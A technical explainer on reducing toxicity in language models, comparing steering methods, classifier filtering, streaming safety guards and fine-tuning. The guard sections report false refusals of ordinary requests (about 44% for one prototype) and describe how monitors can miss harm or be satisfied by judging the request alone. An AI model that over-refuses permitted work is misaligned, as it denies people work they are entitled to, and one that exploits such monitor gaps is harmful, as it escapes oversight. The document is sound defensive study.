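Liu and colleagues took their training data from Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification, a public collection of comments labelled by human annotators. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it toxic, and as non-toxic if none did. This gave about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on a single graphics processor (GPU) took 1 hour 37 minutes for the anti-expert and 14 hours 35 minutes for the expert.

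The guides can be much smaller than the base model. With GPT-2 Small as the expert and anti-expert (124 million weights each, compared with 774 million in the base model), toxicity probability was 0.118, slightly lower than with the large guides, but perplexity was higher, at 38.20.

Toxic examples can be hard to collect, especially for a particular kind of harmful language. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned new pairs of guides on five dataset sizes, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens, and tested each pair on 1,000 prompts. The smallest dataset corresponds to about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the full toxic set, and fine-tuning on it took about three minutes. The resulting guides still lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.527 to roughly GeDi's level, which was 0.363 in the main experiment. More data reduced toxicity further.

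This suggests that a developer could build a custom anti-expert from a few hundred examples, but the 650 comments came from the same general-purpose toxicity dataset. A narrower or subtler kind of harm might need more.

### Steering GPT-3 from outside

Like GeDi, DExperts needs only the base model's output, so Liu and colleagues also tried it on Ada, a version of GPT-3, through OpenAI's API. The API returned log-probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens. These work as well as logits because the two differ only by a constant, which the softmax cancels out. Liu and colleagues reweighted those 100 tokens with their GPT-2 Large guides and sampled from the result.

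Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, and expected maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293, about the same as with GPT-2 as the base model. The guides therefore reduced toxicity in a model they were not built from. Liu and colleagues did not report perplexity for this test, so the results don't show how the guides affected that model's fluency.

### Shared vocabularies and extra forward passes

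Like GeDi, DExperts needs guides that share the base model's vocabulary. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) uses the same formula to give a large model the benefits of fine-tuning without changing its weights. The expert is a small fine-tuned model, and the anti-expert is the same model before fine-tuning. The paper notes that the base model and the anti-expert can come from different families if they share a vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-3 do, but GPT-2 guides cannot steer a Llama model this way because Llama divides text into different tokens.

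A newer technique, from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025), removes this restriction for most current models. It converts each model's next-token probabilities into next-byte probabilities, a byte being the basic unit in which computers store text. For each possible byte, the method adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that match the text so far and continue with that byte. The models then share the same small set of options, so their logits can be combined.

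Hayase and colleagues used this to steer Llama 3.1 8B with two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, one fine-tuned to follow instructions and one not. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, rose from 55.3 to 76.6, while the small fine-tuned model scored only 51.9 alone. They tested general abilities, not toxicity, so it is still unknown whether a pair of toxicity experts would transfer equally well. Generating text byte by byte is also slower than token by token.

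DExperts needs two extra forward passes per token, one for each guide. Liu and colleagues timed 20-token continuations on the same GPU. GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds without steering, 0.186 with small guides and 0.334 with large ones, so DExperts took about 2 to 3.6 times as long. With GPT-2 Medium guides, the size GeDi uses, DExperts took 0.240 seconds, slightly less than GeDi's 0.276 and far less than PPLM's 25.39.

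### Steering with toxic examples only

DExperts can also work without a non-toxic expert. Liu and colleagues tested a version in which the base model takes the expert's place, which changes the rule to

softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻)

This version still reached a toxicity probability of 0.191, lower than GeDi's 0.217. But perplexity rose to 52.02, and distinct-3 fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to a less effective contrast. Unlike the base model, the anti-expert has learned the style of online comments, so subtracting its logits penalizes that style along with the toxicity. The larger multiplier on the base logits may also contribute. Wherever the anti-expert gives two tokens equal logits, the rule triples the gap between their base logits, as a temperature of one third would, which makes the text less varied.

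Avoiding one attribute is easier than producing its opposite. When Liu and colleagues used only a negative anti-expert on prompts that lead to negative text, 4.4% of the continuations were positive. Steering away from negative reviews can produce neutral text, which is not enough when the goal is positive sentiment, although neutral text is enough for detoxification.

DetoxiGen, a later method, is built entirely on this idea. In *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made their anti-expert, which they call a detoxifier, from the base model itself. They left the model's weights unchanged and put 100 virtual tokens in front of the text. Each virtual token is a list of trainable numbers that takes the place of an ordinary word, and they trained these numbers on 160,000 toxic comments until the model continued text toxically. One copy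 of the base model can therefore serve as both generator and detoxifier, which saves a lot of memory but not much computation, because each token still needs a second pass through the base model.

DetoxiGen also subtracts probabilities instead of logits:

new probability ∝ P + α(P − P⁻), with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1

Niu and colleagues chose this form because it worked better in their early experiments, and they set α to 5. With the same anti-expert, the probabilities in the three-token example would become 0 for "stupid", 0.74 for "friendly" and 0.26 for "young". DetoxiGen can therefore rule out a token completely, whereas DExperts can only make it very unlikely. With α = 5, DetoxiGen rules out any token whose probability under the detoxifier is more than 1.2 times its probability under the base model. This threshold is low, so harmless words that are common in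 toxic comments could also exceed it.

On GPT-2 Large, DetoxiGen had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.254, a toxicity probability of 0.115 and a perplexity of 27.54. Niu and colleagues compare these results with the 2021 figures for DExperts, which were 0.314, 0.128 and 32.41. In their own validation runs, unmodified GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 0.400, compared with 0.520 in 2021, so changes in Perspective or in the choice of prompts could explain DetoxiGen's slightly lower toxicity. The comparison of Llama-2-7B with and without DetoxiGen is more reliable. Toxicity probability fell from 0.285 to 0.104, while perplexity rose from 19.65 to 22.94.

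DetoxiGen works best when the generator and detoxifier are the same size. GPT-2 XL had a toxicity probability of 0.124 with its own detoxifier, but 0.230 with one based on GPT-2 Small. DExperts lost no detoxifying power with small guides, probably because it subtracts one small model from another, which cancels their shared weaknesses. When DetoxiGen subtracts a small model from a large one, those weaknesses remain in the difference, mixed with the toxicity signal.

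### How RAD scores the candidates

RAD replaces the pair of guide language models with one reward model, which takes a text and returns a score from 0 to 1. For detoxification, a higher score means less toxic text. To choose each token, Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, use this procedure:

1. Run the base model and keep the k tokens with the highest logits, where k is 20 or 50.
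2. Append each of these tokens to the text so far, which gives k candidate texts.
3. Score every candidate text with the reward model.
4. Multiply each score ρ by a steering strength β and add it to the token's logit.
5. Draw the next token from softmax(z + βρ).

Step 4 multiplies each token's probability by e^(βρ) before rescaling, so only the differences between scores matter. For example, suppose the reward model gives "stupid" 0.40, "friendly" 0.90 and "young" 0.85. With β = 10 and the same base logits as before, their probabilities become 0.01, 0.73 and 0.27.

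The reward model is GPT-2 Small with a new final layer that outputs one number. Deng and Raffel fine-tuned it on 2 million comments from the dataset that Liu and colleagues used, but kept the labels as numbers between 0 and 1 instead of sorting the comments into two groups. For a comment of l tokens, training minimizes

L = Σₜ t(rₜ − r̂)² / (l(l + 1)/2)

where rₜ is the model's score after the first t tokens and r̂ is the correct score for the whole comment. In a four-token comment, the errors after each successive token have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. As in FUDGE, the model learns to predict from an unfinished text how the finished one will turn out. The weights put less emphasis on the first few words, which give little indication of the ending.

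Deng and Raffel tested RAD on GPT-2 Large with the 10,000 non-toxic prompts that Liu and colleagues used. The results below are for k = 20.

| Steering strength | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2 Large) | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.31 |
| β = 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.54 |
| β = 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.06 |
| β = 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.70 |
| β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 19.97 |

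Up to β = 100, toxicity falls steeply with little increase in perplexity. Beyond that, there is hardly any toxicity left to remove, and fluency suffers because a large β magnifies small differences in score. In the example, "friendly" scores 0.90 and "young" scores 0.85. At β = 10, that gap changes their relative odds by a factor of 1.6. At β = 300, the factor is more than 3 million, which overrides the probabilities the base model assigns to the two words.

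Deng and Raffel conclude that RAD outperforms earlier decoding methods, including DExperts, and roughly matches models trained with reinforcement learning. However, their fluency comparison with DExperts is weak. The perplexity they list for DExperts, 32.41, comes from the 2021 experiment in which unmodified GPT-2 Large scored 25.45, but they list 11.31 for the unmodified model.

Better evidence comes from Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*. They re-ran DExperts and a faster variant of RAD with the same top-20 sampling and 1,000 prompts, and the RAD variant had the better balance of toxicity and fluency. They attribute this to training, because a reward model learns to predict toxicity itself, while the DExperts guides learn to predict the next word in toxic or non-toxic text.

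### How caching keeps RAD affordable

RAD reduces the computation needed to score 20 candidates for each token by reusing stored keys and values, as GPT-2 does in ordinary generation, so the reward model doesn't have to process the whole text every time. It can reuse them because the reward model is one-directional, so a token's internal representation doesn't depend on later tokens. In a two-directional classifier, a new token can change the representation of every earlier one, so the classifier has to process the whole text again.

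For a text of m tokens, caching reduces the number of tokens the reward model processes from the order of km² to the order of km. With k = 20 and a 20-token continuation, the reward model processes 400 tokens instead of 4,200, ignoring the prompt.

Deng and Raffel estimated the total computation per token relative to the unmodified base model. LLaMA 65B, a 2023 model from Meta, has 65 billion weights.

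| Method | GPT-2 Large as base | LLaMA 65B as base |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 4.0× | 4.00× |
| GeDi | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| DExperts | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| RAD, k = 20 | 3.4× | 1.03× |

The figure of 4 for PPLM assumes a single update per token, so it greatly understates the computation needed for the usual ten. The other three methods add a fixed amount of computation, which is small compared with that of a very large model. These figures are counts of arithmetic operations, not measured times. Deng and Raffel note that storing and copying the cached representations for every candidate also uses GPU memory and slows generation.

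RAD was less effective on LLaMA than on GPT-2. At β = 100, LLaMA 65B's toxicity probability fell from 0.215 to 0.081, while GPT-2 Large's fell to 0.005. RAD scores text, so its reward model can have a different vocabulary from the language model, but Deng and Raffel suspect that the mismatch between LLaMA's tokens and those of the GPT-2 Small reward model distorted the scores. Results from Troshin and colleagues fit this explanation. They steered Llama-2-7B with a reward model based on TinyLlama, which has the same vocabulary, and reached a toxicity probability of 0.004 at β = 100. But TinyLlama is also larger than GPT-2 Small, which may account for some of the improvement.

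Troshin and colleagues' faster variant, RAD-Q, scores every possible next token in a single pass, so the amount of reward-model computation no longer depends on k. It computes one score for the text so far and then estimates how much each token would raise or lower it. The researchers trained RAD-Q to imitate the original RAD reward model. At β = 100, the two had similar expected maximum toxicity (0.160 for RAD-Q and 0.149 for RAD) and almost the same perplexity, and the researchers describe the results as comparable. But RAD-Q produced a toxic continuation for nearly four times as many prompts, with a toxicity probability of 0.019 compared with 0.005 for RAD.

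RAD-Q is also less flexible in principle, because it builds the scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers. Troshin and colleagues found that it still fit the toxicity data closely. RAD-Q could fail for rules that depend on exact combinations of words, such as a ban on certain pairs of first names and surnames.

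## What does rejecting toxic outputs with a classifier achieve?

Classifier rejection lets the base model write as it normally would and uses a toxicity classifier's score to decide whether the text reaches the reader. There are three main designs:

- Resampling: generate a text, score it, and keep generating new ones until one scores below a threshold.
- Best-of-K: generate K texts, score them all, and return the one with the lowest toxicity score.
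- Streaming: score the text while the model is still writing it, and stop as soon as the score gets too high.

Resampling and best-of-K must generate at least one complete text before the reader sees anything. A streaming classifier can check an answer as it appears on the screen. If it flags the answer, it can stop it early but can't replace it with a better one without the reader noticing.

### Resampling until a text passes

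For detoxification, resampling usually takes little compute because most text is non-toxic. It also avoids the approximation that PPLM and GeDi rely on, because the classifier scores the finished text. With a perfect classifier, the accepted texts would follow the exact distribution p(x | non-toxic).

Real classifiers miss some toxic texts and flag some harmless ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The table shows what happens to 1,000 samples from an ordinary prompt and 1,000 from a prompt that nearly always leads to abusive text.

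| | 10% of samples toxic | 90% of samples toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic samples that pass | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| Harmless samples that pass | 855 of 900 | 95 of 100 |
| All samples that pass | 865 | 185 |
| Toxic share of what passes | 1.2% | 48.6% |
| Average draws per accepted text | 1.16 | 5.4 |

On the ordinary prompt, resampling removes almost 90% of the toxic text and requires 16% more generation. On the difficult prompt, it requires more than five draws per text, and nearly half of the accepted texts are still toxic.

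The classifier is equally accurate in both columns. Filtering divides the odds that a text is toxic by 9.5 (0.95/0.10). Odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 86, but odds of 9 to 1 only fall to roughly even. The same classifier can therefore look excellent on one set of prompts and poor on another.

The calculation also assumes the error rates are the same for every prompt, which is optimistic. Toxic continuations of one prompt tend to resemble each other, so a classifier that misses one will probably miss many of the rest.

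### Picking the best of K

Best-of-K always generates K texts per answer, and it can generate them at the same time. It uses only the order of the classifier's scores, so scores that are all too high or too low don't affect the choice as long as the classifier ranks the texts correctly.

Choosing from K samples must return one of them, so even with a perfect classifier the result is toxic whenever all K are toxic. With K = 4, this happens once in 10,000 times if 10% of samples are toxic, but 66% of the time if 90% are. In the latter case, getting the rate below 5% would take 29 samples. Resampling until a perfect classifier accepts a text would never return a toxic one, but would need ten draws on average when 90% of samples are toxic.

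Best-of-K also discards text when there is nothing wrong with it. If all four samples are polite, it still picks the one with the lowest score. Let F be the share of the model's texts that score no higher than a given text. If no two texts have the same score, best-of-K multiplies that text's probability by

K · (1 − F)^(K − 1)

With K = 4, a text with the median toxicity score becomes half as likely as before. A text that scores higher than 90% of the others becomes 250 times less likely, even if a human reader would find it harmless.

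### The filter of Welbl and colleagues

Welbl and colleagues combined resampling with best-of-K in a filter for their own model. The filter samples a text and accepts it if its toxicity score is below 0.01. Otherwise it samples again, up to a total of K = 4 texts, a limit they set to save computation. If none of the four passes, it returns the one with the lowest score.

The classifier is BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, fine-tuned on CivilComments, a public set of online comments. The training target for each comment was the fraction of annotators who had called it toxic. A threshold of 0.01 is therefore very strict, and roughly means that a text passes only if hardly any annotator would call it toxic. Welbl and colleagues filtered with BERT so that they could keep Perspective as a separate scorer for the evaluation. BERT's accuracy on held-out comments was 96.8%,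 but toxic comments are a small minority of the dataset, so a classifier that never flagged anything would also be right most of the time.

At the error rates in the table, this filter would find no acceptable sample for the difficult prompt 44% of the time. Almost every rejected sample for that prompt is toxic, so the fallback would nearly always return a toxic text, and about 70% of all answers would be toxic. A stricter threshold lets fewer toxic texts through but triggers the fallback more often. The filter also had a weaker effect on difficult prompts in the benchmark. It reduced toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.31 on toxic ones.

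The filter had no visible effect on the quality of the writing. Human raters scored filtered and unfiltered text for comprehensibility, grammar and consistency with the prompt, and the averages differed by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is expected because the filter returns only text that the base model wrote unaided.

### A limit on the loss

Rejection can still change what the model writes about. One way to look for such changes is to measure the model's loss per token on existing documents, such as Wikipedia sentences about men and about women. The loss is the average negative log-probability the model gives each token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. If filtering made the model much worse at one topic, one might expect the loss on that topic to rise sharply.

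Welbl and colleagues proved that it can't rise by much. Their proof covers a version of resampling that accepts every text that passes the classifier and also accepts a flagged text with a small probability ε, so that it can't go on forever. If c(x) is the probability of accepting text x, the filtered model writes x with probability

p_filtered(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance probability over all the texts the base model might write. Z is at most 1, so dividing by it never makes a text less likely. Since c(x) is never below ε, p_filtered(x) is at least ε · p(x). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

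loss per token after filtering ≤ loss per token before − ln(ε)/n

For ε = 0.25 and a text of 20 tokens, the increase is at most 1.386/20, or about 0.07, which raises perplexity by at most about 7%.

The acceptance rate ε in this formula is the lowest rate for any single text, not the average. The filter in the table accepts 86.5% of samples from the ordinary prompt, but it never accepts a flagged text, so its ε is 0 and the bound doesn't apply. Best-of-K has no fixed limit either, because the formula in the previous section approaches zero for the highest-scoring texts.

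### How a filter can silence a topic unnoticed

The bound holds for any classifier, however biased. Welbl and colleagues give the example of one that flags every text mentioning female actors. If 10% of the model's texts mention them and ε = 0.25, filtering reduces that share to 2.7% but raises perplexity on a 20-token text that mentions them by at most 7%.

A smaller ε makes the mismatch worse. With ε = 10⁻⁸, only one in 100 million texts about actresses would pass the filter, so in practice the model would never mention them. Yet on a 500-token biography of an actress, loss per token would rise by at most 0.037, and perplexity by less than 4%. The filter applies its penalty once to the whole document, and loss per token spreads that penalty over all 500 tokens, while the chance of generating the text depends on the full penalty.

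In Welbl and colleagues' measurements, the upper estimates of the increase in loss under best-of-4 were 0.12 for sentences about male actors, 0.13 for female actors, and between 0.09 and 0.12 for four ethnic groups. Resampling with a threshold of 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁸ gave at most 0.03 for any group. The proof shows that even increases this small are compatible with severe bias. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a small gap is not evidence of fairness. Counting how often each group appears in the generated text would be a more direct test.

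Real classifiers are less extreme than the one in the example, but they do tend to give higher toxicity scores to some dialects and to text that mentions minorities. Training a new model on the filtered outputs would carry over the same problem. If the model imitated them perfectly, it would have the same small increase in loss and avoid the same topics.

### Stopping a text while it is being written

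Chat services usually display an answer as the model writes it. As *Kelp* (2025) points out, a classifier that waits for the finished text either delays the answer or lets the user see unsafe content before it can act. Developers have therefore built streaming guards, classifiers that check the text after every token.

*FreoStream* (2026) formally describes the guard as taking the user's request, the answer so far and the newest token at each step, and labeling that token safe or unsafe. The first unsafe label ends the answer. Most of these guards target harmful content in general, such as instructions for violence or crime, and toxicity is only a small part of what they detect.

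A guard that can stop an answer at any token has many chances to stop a harmless one by mistake. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. If a guard wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000, and these errors were independent, it would interrupt about 5% of harmless 500-token answers.

The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) stops an answer only after it has found k harmful tokens, where the developer chooses k. A higher k prevents some false alarms, but the user sees more of a harmful answer before it stops.

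A harder problem is that the guard has to classify an answer before it is finished. An answer about how a poison works may begin the same way whether it ends with first aid or with instructions for making it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes that a guard that acts on the opening may interrupt a legitimate educational answer, while waiting for certainty may let usable instructions through. It also points out that nearly every harmful answer in typical test sets is harmful from its first token, so a guard can score well by classifying the user's request alone. High benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a guard can detect where an answer turns harmful.

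*Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, a guard that estimates how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished answer are, much as FUDGE's classifier predicts the toxicity of a finished text from its first words. In the paper's tests, StreamGuard intervened on time more often and missed fewer unsafe answers than a comparable guard trained to find the point where the text becomes unsafe.

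### How Qwen3Guard finds the first unsafe token

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes an openly released guard. The streaming version adds two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 language model, one for the user's prompt and one for each token of the answer. The guard labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and developers can decide whether to treat controversial text as unsafe. Its policy has eight categories for answers, and one of them, "unethical acts", covers insults, threats, harassment and hate speech as well as misinformation and other conduct.

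Training such a guard requires knowing which token makes an answer unsafe, but most datasets label only whole answers. The Qwen Team generated the missing labels automatically:

1. They cut an unsafe answer off after each token and had several language models continue it from there.
2. A version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete texts judged every continuation. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate.
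3. Another language model judged the unfinished text alone, without guessing how it might go on. This step removes false candidates, because some models write harmful continuations even of harmless openings.
4. The first token that met both conditions became the boundary. All tokens from there on received the answer's original label, and all earlier tokens counted as safe.

The guard flags an answer only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial, so that a single stray score doesn't end the answer. To test the timing, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. Timing was less reliable when the text included a model's written reasoning, which tends to be long and loosely structured, before its answer. In these cases, the guard detected the unsafe content within the first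 128 tokens 66.8% of the time.

Classifiers are somewhat less accurate when they work from unfinished text. On English answers, the largest streaming model had an average F1 score of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete texts. Both averages use whichever treatment of controversial text works better on each benchmark, so a developer who must choose one setting should expect somewhat lower scores.

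The streaming guard needs much less computation than repeatedly checking a growing text because it processes each token once and reuses its earlier results, as RAD's reward model does. Rerunning the complete-text version after every 32 tokens of a 320-token answer would mean processing 1,760 tokens instead of 320, not counting the prompt. For a 3,200-token answer, the complete-text version would process about 50 times as many tokens as the streaming guard.

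### False refusals and computing cost in deployed systems

The most detailed figures from a commercial service come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that block information useful for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They stop answers in the same way a toxicity classifier would.

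Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited content. One classifier checks the user's input. The other is trained to predict from an unfinished answer whether the complete answer will be harmful. It scores the output after every token and stops generation if the score exceeds a threshold.

A single high score stops an answer for good, even if the next sentence would have lowered the score. During training, the score at each token is therefore gradually replaced with the highest score so far. If a harmless answer scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at three successive tokens, the training values become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. The peak now counts as an error at two positions instead of one, which pushes the classifier to avoid such peaks in harmless text.

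*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents the successor system, which evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A linear probe, which is a single layer of weights applied to a model's internal activations, screens all traffic using very little compute. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more compute.

The drawbacks of both systems appear below. The successor's compute figure is Anthropic's own estimate for Claude Opus 4.0, as cited in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models.

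| System | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Added compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | about 44% | no figure |
| Improved 2025 method, same constitution | about 1.74% | no figure |
| Improved 2025 method, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% |
| 2026 two-stage system | 0.05% | about 1% |

The drop from 44% to 0.38 points overstates the progress made in 2025, because the improved system in that comparison covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's constitution, the improved method refused 1.74%, which is the fairer comparison and still a very large reduction. Sharma and colleagues attribute the reduction to a longer list of permitted content, more varied training data and recalibrated thresholds. The 0.38-point increase was measured over 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 additional refusals. Sharma and colleagues note that the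 increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so people who work on a sensitive subject can face a much higher refusal rate than the average.

Most of the 2026 system's reduction in computation comes from screening answers with a lightweight classifier first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 40-fold reduction relative to its own computationally heavy single-stage classifier, not the 2025 system. Using two stages also reduces false refusals, because both must flag an answer before it is refused. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless answers and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, only 0.2% of harmless answers are refused. However, requiring both stages to agree also lowers the detection rate. If the first stage detects 99% of harmful answers and the second detects 95% of those it receives, the system detects 94%.

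Other developers use similar designs. *PGuard* (2026) computes its risk score from activations that the guarded model already produces when predicting the next token, and can pass flagged content to a slower model that reasons about it. The developer chooses whether a flag triggers a report, interrupts the answer or redirects it. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to select content for its slower Safety Reasoner, and sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner asynchronously, without delaying the answer until the check finishes. This keeps the service fast, but the user may read the text before the check is complete.

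False alarms matter far more in these services than in resampling, where each one only requires another draw. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary answers is toxic, and a streaming guard catches 90% of them. With the 5% false-alarm rate from the first table, the guard would correctly stop 90 out of a million answers and wrongly stop about 50,000. Even with a 0.05% rate, it would wrongly stop about 500, more than five for every toxic answer it stopped.

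## How do fine-tuning and RLHF make a model less toxic?

Training-time methods change a model's weights once, after which it runs at its usual speed, whereas controlled decoding and classifier rejection add computation to every generation. Developers can filter the pretraining data, train a pretrained model further on clean web text (DAPT), train it on clean text it wrote itself (SGEAT), or reward it for non-toxic output (RLHF and related methods).

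### Filtering the pretraining data

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To filter that text, a developer scores every document with a toxicity classifier, removes those that score above a threshold, and trains a new model on the rest. Welbl and colleagues trained some of their models this way.

The idea assumes that toxicity comes mainly from the training data. *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) found some support for this in five models trained on the same text, ranging from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. Their toxicity probabilities were all between 57% and 59%, so size made almost no difference.

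Choosing the threshold is difficult. OpenWebText has about 8 million documents, of which 2.1% have a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher. A threshold of 0.5 would remove only about 170,000 documents, but a long article with a single insult might still pass. A lower threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless text. *RealToxicityPrompts* warns that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors in particular, because such classifiers tend to overestimate the toxicity of African American English.

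Blocking whole sources is simpler but less precise. OpenAI excluded pages shared in certain offensive Reddit communities, yet GPT-2's training data still had about twice the proportion of toxic documents found in OpenWebText.

The biggest drawback is the cost of pretraining. Wang and colleagues point out that the right criterion is hard to know in advance, and that trying a different one means pretraining the model again.

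### DAPT

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) avoids this by continuing the training of a finished model on a small, clean part of the data. The version in *RealToxicityPrompts* has three steps:

1. Score every document in OpenWebText with Perspective.
2. Keep the least toxic 2%, about 150,000 documents. The highest toxicity score among them was 0.032.
3. Train GPT-2 on these documents for three epochs, which are complete passes through the data.

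Liu and colleagues did the same with GPT-2 Large and reported that the dataset had about 63 million tokens. Their appendix lists 1.3 million documents instead of 150,000, or only 48 tokens per document. OpenWebText contains no documents that short, so the 1.3 million are probably fragments.

DAPT uses the same loss as pretraining, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training pushes that token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to its own probability. Suppose a clean document continues "My new neighbour is a complete" with "stranger". With the probabilities from the earlier example, the push on each logit is:

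| Next token | Probability | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| stranger | 0.644 | +0.356 |
| professional | 0.237 | −0.237 |
| idiot | 0.087 | −0.087 |
| sandwich | 0.032 | −0.032 |

The loss doesn't single out the insult, and in this step it pushes "professional" down harder than "idiot". "Idiot" becomes less likely only because it is rarely the correct next word in clean text, whereas "professional" sometimes is. Liu and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that training on desirable text can steer a model towards that text but not away from anything.

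Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) works less well in contexts that clean documents rarely contain. After DAPT, GPT-2 still produced at least one toxic continuation for 59% of toxic prompts. *RealToxicityPrompts* suggests that the model may have memorized toxic passages during pretraining, or that such passages are especially hard to unlearn.

The same experiments also tested a method that trains the model further on both toxic and non-toxic text, with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" label before each document. During generation, the "non-toxic" label goes before each prompt. This barely reduced toxicity, which suggests that the model learned only a weak connection between the label and the text.

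### SGEAT

SGEAT (Self-Generation Enabled domain-Adaptive Training) replaces the web documents with text from the model itself. Wang and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Choose the prompts. The simplest version uses none and lets the model write freely.
2. Generate 100,000 texts of up to 1,000 tokens each, with p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1.
3. Score the texts with Perspective and keep the least toxic half.
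4. Train the model on these 50,000 texts for three epochs, with the same loss as DAPT.

The most effective version takes the 25,000 least toxic of the model's freely generated texts, cuts each in half, and prompts the model to continue each first half four times. This gives another 100,000 texts to filter.

SGEAT lowered toxicity more than DAPT did, with a third as many documents, even though its training text was more toxic. The average toxicity score of the SGEAT text was 0.03 to 0.05 after filtering, compared with 0.01 for the DAPT documents. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the model's own output covers the kinds of text it is most likely to generate. They also point to a mismatch in ordinary training, where a model learns to continue human writing but in use has to continue its own.

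Variety in the training text also matters. When Wang and colleagues generated all the training text from the single cleanest prompt, the text's average toxicity was close to zero, but training on it lowered the model's expected maximum toxicity by only 0.04, compared with 0.14 for the full set of prompts. Instructions such as "The following text contains kind, respectful, and reasonable languages" worked less well than no prompt, and an instruction to avoid rude language slightly increased the model's toxicity.

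Training on filtered output teaches the model to imitate texts that a classifier would keep. A model that learned this perfectly would write only texts like those in the cleaner half. But only about 2% of the freely generated texts were toxic before filtering, so most of what the filter removes is harmless. The training text probably also includes few situations in which the model would normally produce abusive text.

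Larger models were harder to detoxify. SGEAT lowered toxicity probability by 27 percentage points in the smallest model but only 16 in the largest. Training the largest model for five epochs instead of three reduced toxicity further, but lowered its average accuracy on nine language tasks by 5.8 points instead of 2.0. Training only adapters, which are small layers added to the model, preserved the largest model's quality better at about the same toxicity.

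### The RLHF objective

Reward-based training lets the model write and then adjusts it according to how good the result was. RLHF looks for the weights that maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is the model's continuation. π_θ is the model being trained, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and r is the reward. E is the average over prompts and over the continuations that π_θ writes. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same continuations, and β is its weight.

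In RLHF proper, the reward comes from a model trained on human judgements. People compare two outputs, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. It estimates the probability that people prefer output y₁ to y₂ as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the outputs' scores and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) is the sigmoid function. For detoxification, developers can instead use a toxicity classifier to compute the reward. The only human judgements used are then the labels people gave to the classifier's training comments.

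The KL term prevents the model from earning a high reward by giving every prompt the same harmless reply. Suppose r is the classifier's probability that a text is non-toxic, so it can't exceed 1, and β = 0.1. A model that answered every prompt with "The weather is lovely today." could get almost the full reward. But if the starting model would have written that sentence once in a million times, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.38, which is more than the reward. Removing only the toxic texts brings a much smaller penalty. If 10% of the starting model's texts are toxic and training removes them all, leaving the others in their original proportions, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(1/0.9), or about 0.01.

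### A PPO run with a toxicity reward

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that most early RLHF work used to maximize this objective. With a toxicity classifier as the reward, a run looks like this:

1. The current model continues a batch of prompts.
2. The classifier scores each finished continuation. The probability of "non-toxic" is the reward.
3. The frozen starting model computes its own probability for each token. The program subtracts β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities from the reward, token by token.
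4. A value model, which learns alongside the main model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token measures how much better or worse things turned out than predicted.
5. The program changes the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely.
6. The updated model writes new continuations, and the cycle starts again.

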